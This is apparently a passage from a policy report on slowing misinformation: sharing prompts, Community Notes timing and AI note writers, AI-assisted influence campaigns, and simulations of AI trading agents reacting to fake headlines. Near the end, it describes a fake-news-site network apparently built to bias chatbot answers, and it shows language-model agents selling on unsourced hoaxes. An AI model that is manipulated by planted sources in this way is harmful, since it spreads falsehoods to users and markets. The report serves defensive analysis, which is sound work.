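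The 14.3 percent figure may itself be too high for ordinary use, because it comes from survey answers about what people would share. The advertising trials found smaller changes in what people actually shared. On the other hand, the network consists entirely of people who had shared unreliable links, and the simulated post always started from a highly connected account that shared nothing else. Both choices help a false post spread and make a prompt look less effective than it might be elsewhere.

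### Why a small effect grows in one model and shrinks in another

In a 2022 simulation of election rumours by Bak-Coleman and colleagues, nudges that reduced individual sharing by 5, 10 and 20 percent cut posts by 15.2, 26.4 and 40.3 percent respectively. In the model by Furutani and colleagues, by contrast, a 14.3 percent effect shrank to 10 percent or less.

The models differ in what happens after someone decides not to share a post. Bak-Coleman and colleagues leave out the network, so each missing share leads to fewer later posts, and nobody else makes up the loss. On the dense follower network, the same people usually hear about the post from someone else. If a user gets 100 chances to pick up a post and has a 2 percent probability of sharing it each time, the probability that the user eventually shares it is 87 percent. If a prompt lowers the probability at each chance by 14.3 percent,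 the overall probability is still 82 percent.

That calculation assumes that people decide afresh each time they see the post. Someone who stops to think and concludes that a claim is false may refuse to share it every time afterwards, in which case seeing the post again wouldn't weaken the prompt's effect.

The models also treat time differently. In the 2022 model, attention to a story fades with age, so a rumour that slows early may never pick up again. In the network model, as in the basic simulation of WhatsApp's forwarding limits, age doesn't reduce attention to a post, so slowing its spread mostly just delays it.

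A simple epidemic formula shows how much depends on the post itself. If everyone is equally connected and each sharer recruits R others at first, the proportion z of people who eventually share a post that takes off satisfies

z = 1 − e^(−Rz)

The table applies a 14.3 percent cut to R.

| R before the prompt | R with the prompt | Eventually share, before | Eventually share, with the prompt | Reduction |
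|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.03 | 31% | 5% | 83% |
| 1.5 | 1.29 | 58% | 41% | 30% |
| 2 | 1.71 | 80% | 70% | 12% |
| 3 | 2.57 | 94% | 90% | 4% |

The same prompt nearly stops a post that was only just spreading but barely reduces the reach of one that would have reached everybody. The effect of a prompt on individual sharing is therefore not always multiplied, or always reduced, as a post spreads. A platform should expect prompts to work best against moderately popular rumours and least well against the biggest ones, which may do the most harm.

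The prompt's measured effect also depends on when sharers are counted. With the four-hour average delay from the network model and a growth factor of 3, early sharing doubles about every 83 minutes. The prompt lengthens this to 106 minutes. After eight hours of such growth, the post would have 58 percent fewer sharers than without the prompt, but the last row of the table suggests it would end up with only 4 percent fewer. A weak prompt can therefore slow early sharing enough to help a correction that arrives within hours, but almost none of that benefit remains if the correction takes days.

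### Measuring both effects at once

Twitter showed its quote prompt to everyone, so the 20 percent fall in sharing includes any knock-on effects, because people who retweet less also give their followers less to retweet. Nobody knows how much the prompt would change one person's behaviour if everyone else's stayed the same, so the result can't settle the dispute.

A platform could measure both the individual and total effects of a prompt by dividing its users into regions with few links between them. In some regions, it would show the prompt to a random 1 percent of users, too few to change what others see, and compare them with other users in the same region to measure the individual effect. To measure the total effect, it would compare regions where everyone sees the prompt with regions where nobody does. If the prompt makes individuals 10 percent less likely to share false posts, a 26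 percent fall in total sharing of those posts would mean that small effects grow across the network, while a 5 percent fall would mean that they shrink.

The platform would have to record sharing both in the first hours and after the post had stopped spreading, since each model may be right about a different period. It would also have to fix those periods in advance. In *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour*, Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues (2025) found in two advertising campaigns on X that the result could change depending on whether they looked at the following hour, six hours or day. The campaigns targeted 967,640 users and had no clear effect, probably because the treatment didn't reach people as intended. A prompt built into the share button would at least avoid that problem.

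## How quickly corrections arrive

Prompts and throttles can slow a post's spread, but this helps little if the correction appears after most of the audience has seen the post. The best public evidence on correction times comes from Community Notes, which lets X users add corrections to each other's posts. X publishes the notes, the ratings and the scoring code, so researchers can work out to the minute when each note became visible.

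### How a note gets published

On X, volunteers propose a short note, usually with a source, under a post they consider misleading. Other volunteers rate the note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. The public sees the note only if it reaches the status "Currently Rated Helpful". Most notes stay at "Needs More Ratings", and X locks a note's status after two weeks.

A majority of helpful ratings isn't enough, because raters who usually disagree must agree that the note helps. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, describes the core of the algorithm. It counts the three ratings as 1, 0.5 and 0 and predicts each one as

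rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

The first two terms are the overall average and rater u's usual generosity. The algorithm also uses past ratings to infer the positions of the rater (f_u) and the note (f_n) on a scale that largely matches left and right. It treats whatever generosity and politics can't explain as the note's own helpfulness, i_n. X shows the note if i_n is at least 0.40, f_n isn't too far to either side, and the note passes some further checks.

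Suppose 16 right-leaning and four left-leaning users rate a note. All 16 find it helpful and none of the four do, so 80 percent approve. Because the ratings split along political lines, the algorithm in effect gives each side equal weight, which lowers the note's support to about 50 percent.

Notes with few ratings also get lower scores. By Laprevotte's calculation, the algorithm treats each note as if it had started with about nine ratings of zero helpfulness. If a note has k ratings, and r is their average support after allowing for generosity and politics, it needs

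r ≥ 0.40 × (1 + 9/k)

With ten ratings, r must be at least 0.76, but with 50 ratings 0.47 is enough. This makes it harder for a few friends to push a note through, but a good note has to wait for more ratings.

### What a note does to a post's spread

Posts that get notes tend to be more popular than posts that don't, so a simple comparison of the two groups would be misleading. Three studies dealt with this in different ways.

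Renault, Restrepo-Amariles and Troussel-Clément (2024), in *Collaboratively adding context to social media posts*, compared tweets whose note scored just above the 0.40 threshold with tweets whose note scored just below it and never appeared. They applied difference-in-differences, the method from the study of trading halts, to the number of retweets per hour.

Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2024) used the same method on a larger sample in *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media*. They paired each post that got a note with a post that had a similar author, topic and tone but no note. Renault and his two co-authors also worked on this study, so it isn't an independent check on theirs.

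*Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues, 2025) used synthetic control. It compared each post that received a note with a weighted mix of posts whose proposed notes never appeared. The weights were chosen so that, until the note appeared, the mix gained views, likes, replies and reposts at almost the same pace as the post. The estimated effect is the difference between the two after the note appeared.

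| | Renault and colleagues | Chuai and colleagues | Slaughter and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts in the main estimate | 575 with a note, 711 without | 40,968 in matched pairs | 6,757 with a note, 33,321 without |
| Period | December 2022 to December 2023 | October 2022 to June 2024 | March to June 2023 |
| Fall in reposts after the note | 49% | 62% | 46% |

The studies agree more closely than the table suggests. Slaughter and colleagues list monthly estimates by Chuai's team for March to June 2023, which range from 46 to 55 percent. The effect in the team's data rose from about 25 percent in the first month to 71 percent in the last, so the estimate depends on the period studied.

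A note mainly changes what people do with a post they have already seen. X doesn't rank a post lower because it has a note, according to Renault and colleagues, so the fall in retweets comes from readers' reactions. Slaughter's team found that reposts fell by 46 percent after a note, but views fell by only 13.5 percent. Some authors also delete the post. Renault's team found that authors had deleted 15.8 percent of tweets whose note scored just above the threshold, compared with 8.6 percent of those just below it.

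### Why halving the spread prevents so little of it

Although a note halved later retweets, Renault and colleagues estimated that notes reduced the total number by only 16 to 21 percent. Both figures can be true because a note can't undo sharing that has already happened:

overall reduction = reduction after the note × share of reposts still to come

In the study's data, half of all retweets came within five hours of posting and 80 percent within 16, while the average note took 15.5 hours to appear. If a note arriving at that point halved the remaining retweets, it would prevent about 10 percent of the total. The study's estimate is higher because the most visible tweets got their notes sooner.

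Slaughter and colleagues found that notes reduced reposts by 11.6 percent overall, and they broke the effect down by how quickly the note appeared. Dividing the overall reduction by the reduction after the note appeared gives the share of reposts that were still to come at that point.

| Note appeared after | Fall in reposts after the note | Reposts still to come | Overall fall |
|---|---|---|---|
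| 1–12 hours | 49.6% | 50% | 24.9% |
| 12–23 hours | 44.1% | 28% | 12.3% |
| 23–47 hours | 38.8% | 11% | 4.3% |
| More than 47 hours | 6.2% | 2% | 0.1% |

Notes in the slowest group prevented about two reposts per post, too few to distinguish from none. They may have drawn attention to old posts, since views after the note grew 13.6 percent more than in the comparison. The table doesn't prove that slow notes would have worked as well as fast ones if they had come sooner, because fast notes may go to more blatant falsehoods, which readers are more willing to drop.

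### Measuring the delay

The typical visible note appears 14 to 18 hours after the post. Razuvayevskaya, Tayebi and colleagues (2025), in *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd*, found a median delay of 15.3 hours for notes written between January 2023 and May 2025. Renault's team found a median of 14.3 hours, and Chuai's team found 18.1. The averages differ far more, from 15.5 to 65.7 hours, probably because some samples include more notes that arrived days late, which raise the average much more than the median.

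Corrections can be slower during a crisis. In a sample of false claims about hurricanes in 2024, notes took 46 hours on average to appear, and only one post in ten got a note. A note that late prevents very little, according to the table above.

In 2025, the Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas, a research group, reported a much longer average of 14 days. This measures the time from a note's submission to its publication, so it leaves out the time before anyone wrote the note. It is also hard to reconcile with the 21.7 hours that Razuvayevskaya and colleagues found between a note's creation and its helpful status. X locks a note's status after two weeks, so the 14 days may partly reflect when decisions became final. Either way, readers of a false post don't typically experience a 14-day delay.

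Writing and rating notes both take hours. For health posts, *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) reports a median of 10.4 hours before the first note and another 7.2 hours before raters reach a verdict. Across all topics, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues found a median of 6.2 hours for rating. So even a note written as soon as a post appeared would typically become visible only after half the retweets had happened.

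### How much friction a 15-hour note would need

A note's usefulness depends only on the ratio of correction time to spreading time, so the retweet figures can show how much slower posts would have to spread for a note that arrives after 15 hours to be useful. A smooth curve through Renault's two points (50 percent of retweets by five hours and 80 percent by 16) puts the first fifth of retweets within about an hour. The table stretches that curve over longer periods to represent slower spreading and assumes that a note halves later sharing.

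| Posts spread | Retweets still to come at 15 hours | Overall reduction from the note |
|---|---|---|
| At normal speed | 22% | 11% |
| Half as fast | 39% | 20% |
| A third as fast | 50% | 25% |
| A fifth as fast | 62% | 31% |
| A fifteenth as fast | 81% | 40% |

Few kinds of friction slow sharing that much. In the earlier example, a sharing prompt of realistic strength lengthened the early doubling time by 28 percent, from 83 to 106 minutes. If it lengthened a post's whole life by the same proportion, the note's contribution would rise only from 11 to about 14 percent. This calculation leaves out the retweets that friction prevents directly by making people give up on sharing.

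### AI writers join the queue

X admitted the first AI note writer to Community Notes in September 2025. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), written by people who work on the system, describes how such a program gets access. The program receives posts that users have flagged, either by requesting a note or by asking something like whether the post is true. It must first pass automated checks for working links, abuse and opinionated wording on its 50 latest drafts. After that, people rate its notes under the same rules as everyone else's.

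The writer's daily quota depends on its hit rate. This is the number of its notes rated helpful minus the number rated unhelpful, divided by the number of its notes that have enough ratings or a verdict. A hit rate of 10 percent allows 50 notes a day, and 20 percent allows 500.

AI accounts quickly came to write a large share of X's Community Notes. The Columbia Journalism Review's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) found that eight AI accounts wrote 5 to 10 percent of the notes visible each day. In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI contributors wrote 50.3 percent, according to Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes*. In June, X's own program, the Community Writer, wrote 52 percent by itself. Miller and colleagues report that the daily number of visible notes, human and AI combined, rose by 86 percent between September 2025 and September 2026.

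An AI writer can work fast and still be late, because it has to wait for posts to reach it. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer from November 2025 to January 2026 and compared its 1,614 notes with human notes on the same posts. Raters near the political centre scored the AI notes about ten percentage points higher. But two-thirds of the human notes came before the AI notes, and early notes collect more ratings. As a result, X showed 13 percent of the AI notes, compared with 18 percent of the human notes. The AI notes that succeeded took a median of 7.4 hours to reach helpful status, compared with 5.9 hours for human notes.

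The Community Writer has less of this problem because it qualifies for a larger feed, which posts enter after a single sign of doubt from users. Half of the posts are at most 185 minutes old when they enter that feed, and a tenth are at most nine minutes old. On posts where someone else also proposed a note, the Community Writer proposed its note first 60 percent of the time.

If such a program wrote a note three hours after a post and raters needed six more hours, the note would appear nine hours after the post. By the curve used above, about 35 percent of retweets would not yet have happened, compared with 22 percent at 15 hours. The note would then prevent about 17 percent of all retweets instead of 11, though most of the remaining delay would be rating time.

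### The shortage of ratings

AI writers don't seem to have sped up rating. R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a think-tank report on the seven months to March 2026, found a median time to verdict of 6.0 hours for AI notes and 6.3 for human ones, a difference that could be due to chance. But volunteers supplied far fewer ratings for every AI note that became visible (304) than for every human one (908).

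For each rating received, X showed about three times as many AI notes as human ones. It showed 18.0 percent of AI notes and 8.9 percent of human notes, and the average AI note received about 55 ratings, compared with 81 for the average human note. This doesn't mean that AI would do three times as well on the same posts, because the AI writers had some advantages. They chose from posts that users had already flagged, and all their notes called the post misleading. Almost 18 percent of human notes argued that the post was not misleading, and X doesn't display such notes to the public.

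Unneeded notes also take up raters' time. R Street counted 277,282 ratings in which raters described an AI note as unnecessary, often because the program had fact-checked a joke. To save ratings, the Community Writer deletes its own weak notes, sometimes after only three ratings. In June 2026, its notes received 22 percent of all ratings and made up 52 percent of visible notes.

Only about one note in ten becomes visible, and lack of ratings is a major reason. Laprevotte examined 529,847 unpublished notes that had passed all the core algorithm's conditions except the helpfulness threshold. A third of them would also meet that threshold if they received more ratings like the ones they already had. But among the older notes in this group, 44 percent received no more ratings from established raters after the first day.

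Laprevotte proposes publishing a note once its support is at least as strong, on eight measures, as that of several notes X has already published. In a replay of 857,256 notes, the rule added 35,945 publications, and a sample of Community Notes raters judged the added notes about as helpful as those that only X's rule published. The rule would improve coverage more than speed, because when both systems published a note, the new rule was a median of 0.9 hours faster.

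In February 2026, X also introduced Collaborative Notes, in which an AI drafts a note and revises it in response to volunteers' suggestions. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) examined 19,146 versions of notes on 10,600 posts. The feedback generally made the notes more helpful, but these notes took longer to reach a verdict and appeared less often than notes written by humans or AI alone, again because too few people had rated them.

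### When there is nothing reliable to cite

An AI writer can look up an established fact in seconds, but in the first hours of a news event the web may contain little except rumour. *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* (DiResta, 2026) describes a case that followed the Los Angeles mayoral primary of 2 June 2026. The Associated Press feed added new votes for one group of candidates a minute before it added those for another. Someone took a screenshot during that minute, when Spencer Pratt, a conservative challenger, seemed to have received none of about 24,000 new votes. He had in fact received 21,870, more than either of his main rivals.

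X's Collaborative Notes tool then confirmed that results had shown a batch with no votes for Pratt, which was true of the screenshot, but missed that the batch was incomplete. Grok, X's chatbot, at first called the result anomalous, though it added that the data might be incomplete. Both gave accurate answers later, once better information was available online, so a faster program would have made the same mistake sooner.

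Human raters kept both the mistaken notes and the accurate ones from appearing. DiResta found 60 notes on 29 posts that had about 25 million views in total. Fifty-one notes debunked the claim, many citing official results, but none of the 60 became visible. Most had plenty of ratings, but the raters didn't agree across political lines, so the rule that protects readers from one-sided notes also blocked accurate ones.

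An unapproved draft can do damage too. In October 2025, an AI writer proposed a note wrongly saying that a new MSNBC video of a protest in Boston dated from 2017. Raters never approved the note, but CJR reports that screenshots of it spread and led Senator Ted Cruz to publish a post that he later deleted.

### Whether faster correction can replace slower spread

Arithmetically, faster correction can replace slower spread. A note added to an ordinary post after five hours prevents as much sharing as a note added after 15 hours to a post that spreads a third as fast. Faster correction is better where possible, because it doesn't delay true posts while people check false ones.

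But correction can speed up only so far while people have to rate each note, and it can't start before there is evidence. Friction can start immediately, and it reduces the number of people who see a false claim, whereas most of the later views still happen after a note is added. Neither helps much in a case like the Los Angeles rumour if raters never agree on a note. Slowing the posts would then have given other corrections, such as the federal prosecutor's statement that the claim was false, more time to circulate, but no note would have appeared.

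Friction can delay raters as well as other reviewers, because many raters find a note by seeing the post. If a note needs 50 ratings and one viewer in 2,000 supplies one, the note appears after 100,000 views, whether those take three hours or nine. In that case, slowing the post doesn't reduce the number of people who see it uncorrected. X avoids some of this delay by notifying contributors about notes that need ratings. A platform that slows a suspicious post would have to send the proposed note directly to raters, or it could lose much of the time it gained.

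## What changes when machines write, share and trade

AI can raise both the speed and the volume of false content, but delay helps mainly with speed. Slowing a false post gives reviewers more time to check it, but if ten times as many posts need review, the reviewers fall behind however slowly each post spreads.

### Why a longer hold doesn't add reviewers

Suppose a platform holds 1,000 suspicious posts an hour, its staff can check 200 an hour, and it releases any unchecked post after two hours. Once the queue has filled, 800 posts go out unchecked every hour.

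share checked = reviews per hour ÷ posts held per hour = 200 ÷ 1,000 = one in five

The length of the hold doesn't appear in this formula. A 12-hour hold would make each of the 800 posts wait ten hours longer, true ones included, and staff would still check one in five. With no time limit, nothing would go out unchecked, but the backlog would grow by 800 posts an hour. After a day it would contain 19,200 posts, which would take four days of round-the-clock work to clear.

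Delay helps with a temporary surge. Suppose reviewers can check 200 posts an hour, and 1,000 an hour arrive for three hours before the flow drops to 100. At the end of the surge, 2,400 posts are left. Working from the oldest, the reviewers need 12 hours to reach the last one, so a 12-hour hold is enough to check everything. A longer hold also gives them more posts to choose from and more evidence about each. But programs can keep up a high volume for months, leaving reviewers no quiet period in which to catch up.

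To check a larger share of the posts it holds, the platform has to hold fewer, choose better which ones to check, or add human or machine reviewers. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 posts are harmful. Staff who pick posts at random catch ten. If software flags 90 percent of the harmful posts and 10 percent of the harmless ones, it flags 45 harmful posts and 95 harmless ones, or 140 in total. Staff can check all 140 and catch the 45 harmful ones, and the platform can release the other 860 immediately.

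If the volume then rises tenfold with the same mix, the software flags 1,400 posts, staff check one in seven, and they catch about 64 of the 500 harmful ones. Even if the software flagged only the 500 harmful posts, staff could check just 200, so the software would have to make some final decisions itself. X's Community Notes is only partly automated, because AI writes many of the notes but people still rate them.

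### Limits on messages and accounts

Most friction depends on counts, such as the number of times a message is forwarded, interactions with a single post or posts from a single account. These counts mean less when AI can reword a claim with almost no effort. Copies of a video can already each stay below a circuit breaker's threshold, and differently worded posts that make the same claim are harder for a platform to match than copies are.

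Limits per account have a similar weakness. If each account is limited to 20 shares a day, someone with 1,000 accounts can still share 20,000 times. The limit is therefore only as strong as the obstacles to opening and running more accounts, and AI reduces the work of running them. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a network that used invented American and Chinese immigrant personas. Its operators asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage interactions across several platforms.

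Pauses also deter software less than they deter people. If people have to wait five seconds before each of 10,000 shares, they spend almost 14 hours waiting in total. A program that runs 100 accounts in parallel gets through the same pauses in a little over eight minutes. Suppose people make 900 of every 1,000 shares and bots (automated accounts) make the other 100. If a pause makes 30 percent of the people give up and none of the bots, bots then make almost 14 percent of the remaining shares, up from 10 percent. The pause would still reduce sharing overall, including people's sharing of what the bots post.

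### How bots and people responded to Twitter's measures

Action against accounts may hinder bots more than making them wait. Karami, Kordzadeh and Harn (2026), in *Deterrence Effects of Social Media Interventions on Health Misinformation Dissemination*, studied 81 false claims about cancer on Twitter from 2011 to 2021. They collected US users' tweets about these claims and trained software to identify the tweets that supported the claims, with about 80 percent accuracy. They used Botometer, a tool that estimates from an account's behaviour whether a program runs it. On average, it classified 48.5 percent of the accounts as bots, and these produced 59.1 percent of the activity.

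The researchers estimated the lasting change after Twitter introduced each of three kinds of measures.

| Measure | Bot accounts | Bot activity | People and their activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing accounts and content, from February 2017 | −84% | −98% | No significant change |
| Reducing visibility, from June 2018 | −87% | −86% | No significant change |
| Labels and other information, from September 2020 | −72% | No significant change | No significant change |

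The results for people leave open whether the measures had an effect. The estimate for labels is a fall of almost half in the number of people sharing the claims, but it is so imprecise that a large rise is also possible.

The study found large falls in bot activity, but it had no comparison group that Twitter left alone. Botometer could score only two-thirds of the accounts, because many of the others were suspended or no longer existed. The data end before ChatGPT's release in 2022, and newer programs can be harder to detect because they can vary their wording and timing. None of the three measures relied on delay alone, so the study is stronger evidence for acting against automated accounts than for delaying them.

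### How far AI-made campaigns have spread

Recent campaigns show that producing more content doesn't guarantee a larger audience. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described one Russian and one Iranian campaign that had used ChatGPT. OpenAI rates the impact of such campaigns from 1 to 6, and few score above 2. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* that OpenAI gave the Russian campaign a 5 and the Iranian one a 4.

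The Russian operators ran a supposed research centre in Latin America, whose local staff apparently didn't know whom they worked for. The operators used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. One fake recording appeared during protests in Bolivia in May. In it, a supposed employee of the state water company said the government was about to declare an emergency and cut off water to La Paz. The claim spread widely enough for the government to deny it.

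The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed almost 100 articles in about a dozen publications, one of which had nearly 2 million Facebook followers. They also used ChatGPT to write batches of social media comments in English and Persian. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that these comments drew few likes, views or replies. The comments seem to have had less success than the articles, although they are easier to produce in bulk.

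The more successful parts depended on people. Local staff wrote much of the Russian centre's material, and editors accepted the Iranian articles. A longer delay before publication would have helped only if the editors had used it to check who had written the articles. OpenAI thought that both campaigns "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with AI making some of the work easier. For example, Huo (2026) reports in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* that the Russian operators also used ChatGPT to update their bosses.

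This evidence has gaps. OpenAI can directly see only how people use its own models, and its report *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that operators may use different AI models at different stages. The campaigns OpenAI catches may also be clumsier than those it misses. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) writes that AI can improve the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but that it is still unclear whether these campaigns change public opinion.

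Some influence campaigns may not need people to share anything. *The next election influence campaign will target your AI chatbot* (Johnson, 2026) describes a network of fake local news sites covering 14 US states. Researchers believe its purpose is to make chatbots favour certain candidates. If a chatbot repeats a false claim from such a site in thousands of private answers, forwarding limits and sharing prompts don't apply because there is no viral post to slow down.

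### False news and share prices

A false report can move financial markets within minutes. On 22 May 2023, Twitter users shared an apparently AI-generated image of smoke near the Pentagon and claimed there had been an explosion. The Independent's *Fake AI image of Pentagon exploding goes viral on Twitter* reports that one prominent account posted the claim at 10:06 a.m. and that the US stock market was down 0.26 percent by 10:10. The S&P 500 fell by about 0.3 percent in all, while gold and government bonds briefly rose, according to a fact check in the Dumas Clarion.

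The local fire department denied the explosion just before 10:30, according to Kertscher of the fact-checking site PolitiFact. The Star's *Fake image of a Pentagon explosion briefly goes viral* (2023) reported that the dip in prices lasted ten minutes, so they had probably recovered by then. Traders may have noticed that nobody was confirming the report. Snopes said only that the image may have caused the dip.

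The 0.3 percent fall did not trigger a market-wide halt, which requires a fall of 7 percent. Even a 15-minute halt starting at 10:10 would have ended a few minutes before the fire department's denial.

A virality circuit breaker would probably have been too slow as well, because stock prices moved within a few minutes, once traders were among those who had seen the image. BusinessToday's *Fake image of Pentagon explosion sends jitters through stock markets* (2023) reports that two tweets drew over half a million views in a few hours. If one viewer in 20 had reacted, they would have produced about 25,000 interactions, a quarter of the trigger Goodman and Kornbluh proposed.

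A false headline moved prices much further on 7 April 2025, apparently without the use of AI. According to the headline, Kevin Hassett, a White House adviser, had said President Trump was considering a 90-day pause in tariffs for every country except China. The claim spread on X, and the television channel CNBC repeated it. The S&P 500, down as much as 4.7 percent earlier that morning, rose to a gain of 3.4 percent. It lost those gains after the White House called the report fake news, within about half an hour of the first posts.

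Trading wasn't halted market-wide that day either, because the earlier fall hadn't reached 7 percent and the US rule doesn't cover rises. False good news therefore can't trigger a halt. If the rule also covered rises, real news would have triggered one two days later, when Trump announced a similar pause and the S&P 500 closed up about 9.5 percent.

### What officials say about AI trading

The IMF (2024) examined AI trading in its *Global Financial Stability Report* and considered the current risks to be contained. It found little evidence that firms had built sophisticated, fully autonomous trading agents. The firms and experts it consulted expected people to stay involved in decisions, especially large ones, for another three to five years.

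The IMF was more worried that, as adoption grew, AI models might make similar decisions under stress and sell the same assets together. It therefore recommended that regulators and exchanges determine whether they needed new trading halts or different settings for existing ones. It also warned that badly designed halts could increase volatility, citing Vereckey's article on the model by Chen and colleagues. The chapter proposed no specific thresholds, but it asked exchanges and clearing houses to review their margin requirements, the collateral that traders must post against losses, because AI could make prices move faster.

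Adoption has since grown quickly. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) reports that the brokerage Robinhood had more than 150,000 accounts for AI trading agents by September 2026. It also mentions that the Bank of England publicly warned in mid-2026 that autonomous agents could trigger a market meltdown. In June 2026, Democrats on a US House committee sent the SEC's chair 13 questions about AI agents that trade alike. Neither the warning nor the questions created new rules for trading halts.

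Some rules already require faster controls. In the United States, brokers that give clients access to the market must block orders above preset credit or capital limits. The European Union requires algorithmic traders to have a kill switch that can cancel all their unexecuted orders. Wang and Saxena examined 15 academic designs for AI trading agents, and none described a way to stop trading without waiting for the language model to respond.

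### An experiment with AI traders and halts

Wang and Saxena then tested how such agents would behave. They gave three language models, from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Google, a position of 300 shares and asked each model for one order in each of many market situations. In some situations, the model saw an unsourced headline saying that the SEC was investigating the company's accounts. The DeepSeek and Google models always sold after this headline, and the OpenAI model sold in 77 percent of cases. When the models sold, they nearly always sold the whole position.

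The researchers also replayed the Pentagon hoax. The DeepSeek model sold in 99 percent of cases and the Google model in 90 percent. The OpenAI model almost always held its shares, usually with the explanation that the report needed confirmation.

They next simulated a market with up to 800 agents that behaved as the models had, each making a decision every four minutes. Other traders bought whenever the price fell below the share's true value of $100. The table shows the average largest fall in price with 400 agents based on the DeepSeek model. In the second case, a large sale by someone else starts the crash.

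| Control | Fake headline | Crash started by a large sale |
|---|---|---|
| No AI agents in the market | 0.1% | 9.2% |
| Agents without controls | 9.6% | 17.3% |
| Exchange pause (Limit Up-Limit Down) | 8.2% | 12.9% |
| Automatic freeze on agents' orders | 1.1% | 9.2% |
| Loss limits that stop an agent from trading | 3.6% | 9.2% |
| Second source required for news | 0.1% | 17.3% |

The exchange pause never started in 300 runs with the fake headline and 200 or 400 agents. Limit Up-Limit Down compares the price with its average over the past five minutes, and the agents' sales were spread over about four minutes. Suppose a price falls steadily from $100 to $92 in four minutes. The five-minute average is then $96.80. The lower edge of a 5 percent band is $91.96, so the price never reaches it. If the same fall took one minute, the average would still be $99.20 and the edge $94.24, so the price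 would reach the edge before falling to $92.

In the crash started by a large sale, trading paused about twice per run. The pauses made the fall smaller but couldn't remove the agents' effect, because their orders waited in line until trading resumed. A person might use a five-minute pause to reconsider an order, but an agent will do so only if its designer has programmed it to.

The automatic freeze worked better because it triggered faster and didn't depend on the model's judgment. It blocked new orders from the agents for ten minutes after any unusually sharp fall within 60 seconds. It also caused some false alarms in a calm market with 400 agents, at a rate of 0.6 an hour with the DeepSeek model and 2.4 an hour with Google's.

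The effect of the loss limits also depended on what agents did when they reached them. In the table, an agent that has lost 3 percent stops trading. When agents sold at that point instead, 400 of 450 simulated shocks ended with the price falling by more than half, as each wave of sales pushed other agents past their limits.

The crashes may be less likely in practice. The simulated market resembled a thinly traded stock, and in the main version, all agents held the same number of shares and made decisions equally often. When each agent made decisions at its own interval of between one and ten minutes, 400 agents crashed the market after the headline in only 13 percent of runs, though 600 still did so in 97 percent. The simulation is good evidence that existing single-stock pauses can miss a fall spread over a few minutes, but weaker evidence about how often AI agents would cause such a fall.

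These agents are also slow by market standards. They take four minutes to decide, so a speed bump of 350 microseconds makes no difference to them. When the DeepSeek agents decided every minute instead of every four, the crash started by a large sale deepened from 17.3 to 35.9 percent.

### Whether identity checks and machine review can restore the balance

The same technology, combined with better identity checks, could plausibly restore the balance between false content and its correction. A platform could set its limits per verified person instead of per account. With a limit of 20 shares a day, someone who runs 1,000 accounts could then share only 20 times a day instead of 20,000, while ordinary users would notice little change.

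Weaker checks can also make large networks of accounts more expensive. Karami and colleagues mention that X has charged a small fee for new accounts in some regions to deter bots. A one-dollar fee would hardly trouble a single user, but it would cost the owner of 5,000 accounts $5,000, and they would have to pay again to replace any that were banned.

However, some people have no suitable documents for an identity check, and others, such as dissidents, have good reason to stay anonymous. A platform could reduce this problem by letting unverified accounts post under a lower limit, but then an operator could again get around the limit by running many accounts.

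Knowing who posted something doesn't establish whether it is true. The local staff of the Russian research centre were real people and could have passed an identity check. After the Pentagon hoax, The New Arab's *Fake image of a Pentagon explosion briefly goes viral* quoted a critic who blamed Twitter's sale of verification badges. A proper identity check is stricter than a paid badge, but it wouldn't stop someone from taking over a trusted account. Wang and Saxena replayed four hoaxes that had come from a hacked news account, fake verified accounts and a press-release service. They think all four would probably have passed a check of the source's label.

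Unlike human review, automated review can grow with the volume of AI-written posts. But adding machine reviewers helps less if they make the same mistakes. Two reviewers that each miss 10 percent of harmful posts will together miss only 1 percent if their errors are independent, but still 10 percent if they use the same model and miss the same posts. Wang and Saxena cite a study of a prediction market in which ten similar AI forecasters were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent ones.

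A model may also recognise a famous hoax without being able to judge a new one. In 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to report falsely that explosions at the White House had injured Barack Obama. The Google model sold in 28 percent of cases when Wang and Saxena showed it this tweet, and it usually identified the hoax. When they replaced Obama's name with "the President", the model sold in 96 percent of cases.

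Even imperfect versions of these measures could make delay useful again. In the earlier example, 10,000 suspicious posts an hour overwhelmed a staff who could check 200, even with software to sort them. If limits per person cut the flow to 1,000, the software would flag 140, and staff could check them all. The platform would then have to hold those posts only until staff had checked them. This depends on the software staying as accurate when people write posts to get past it.
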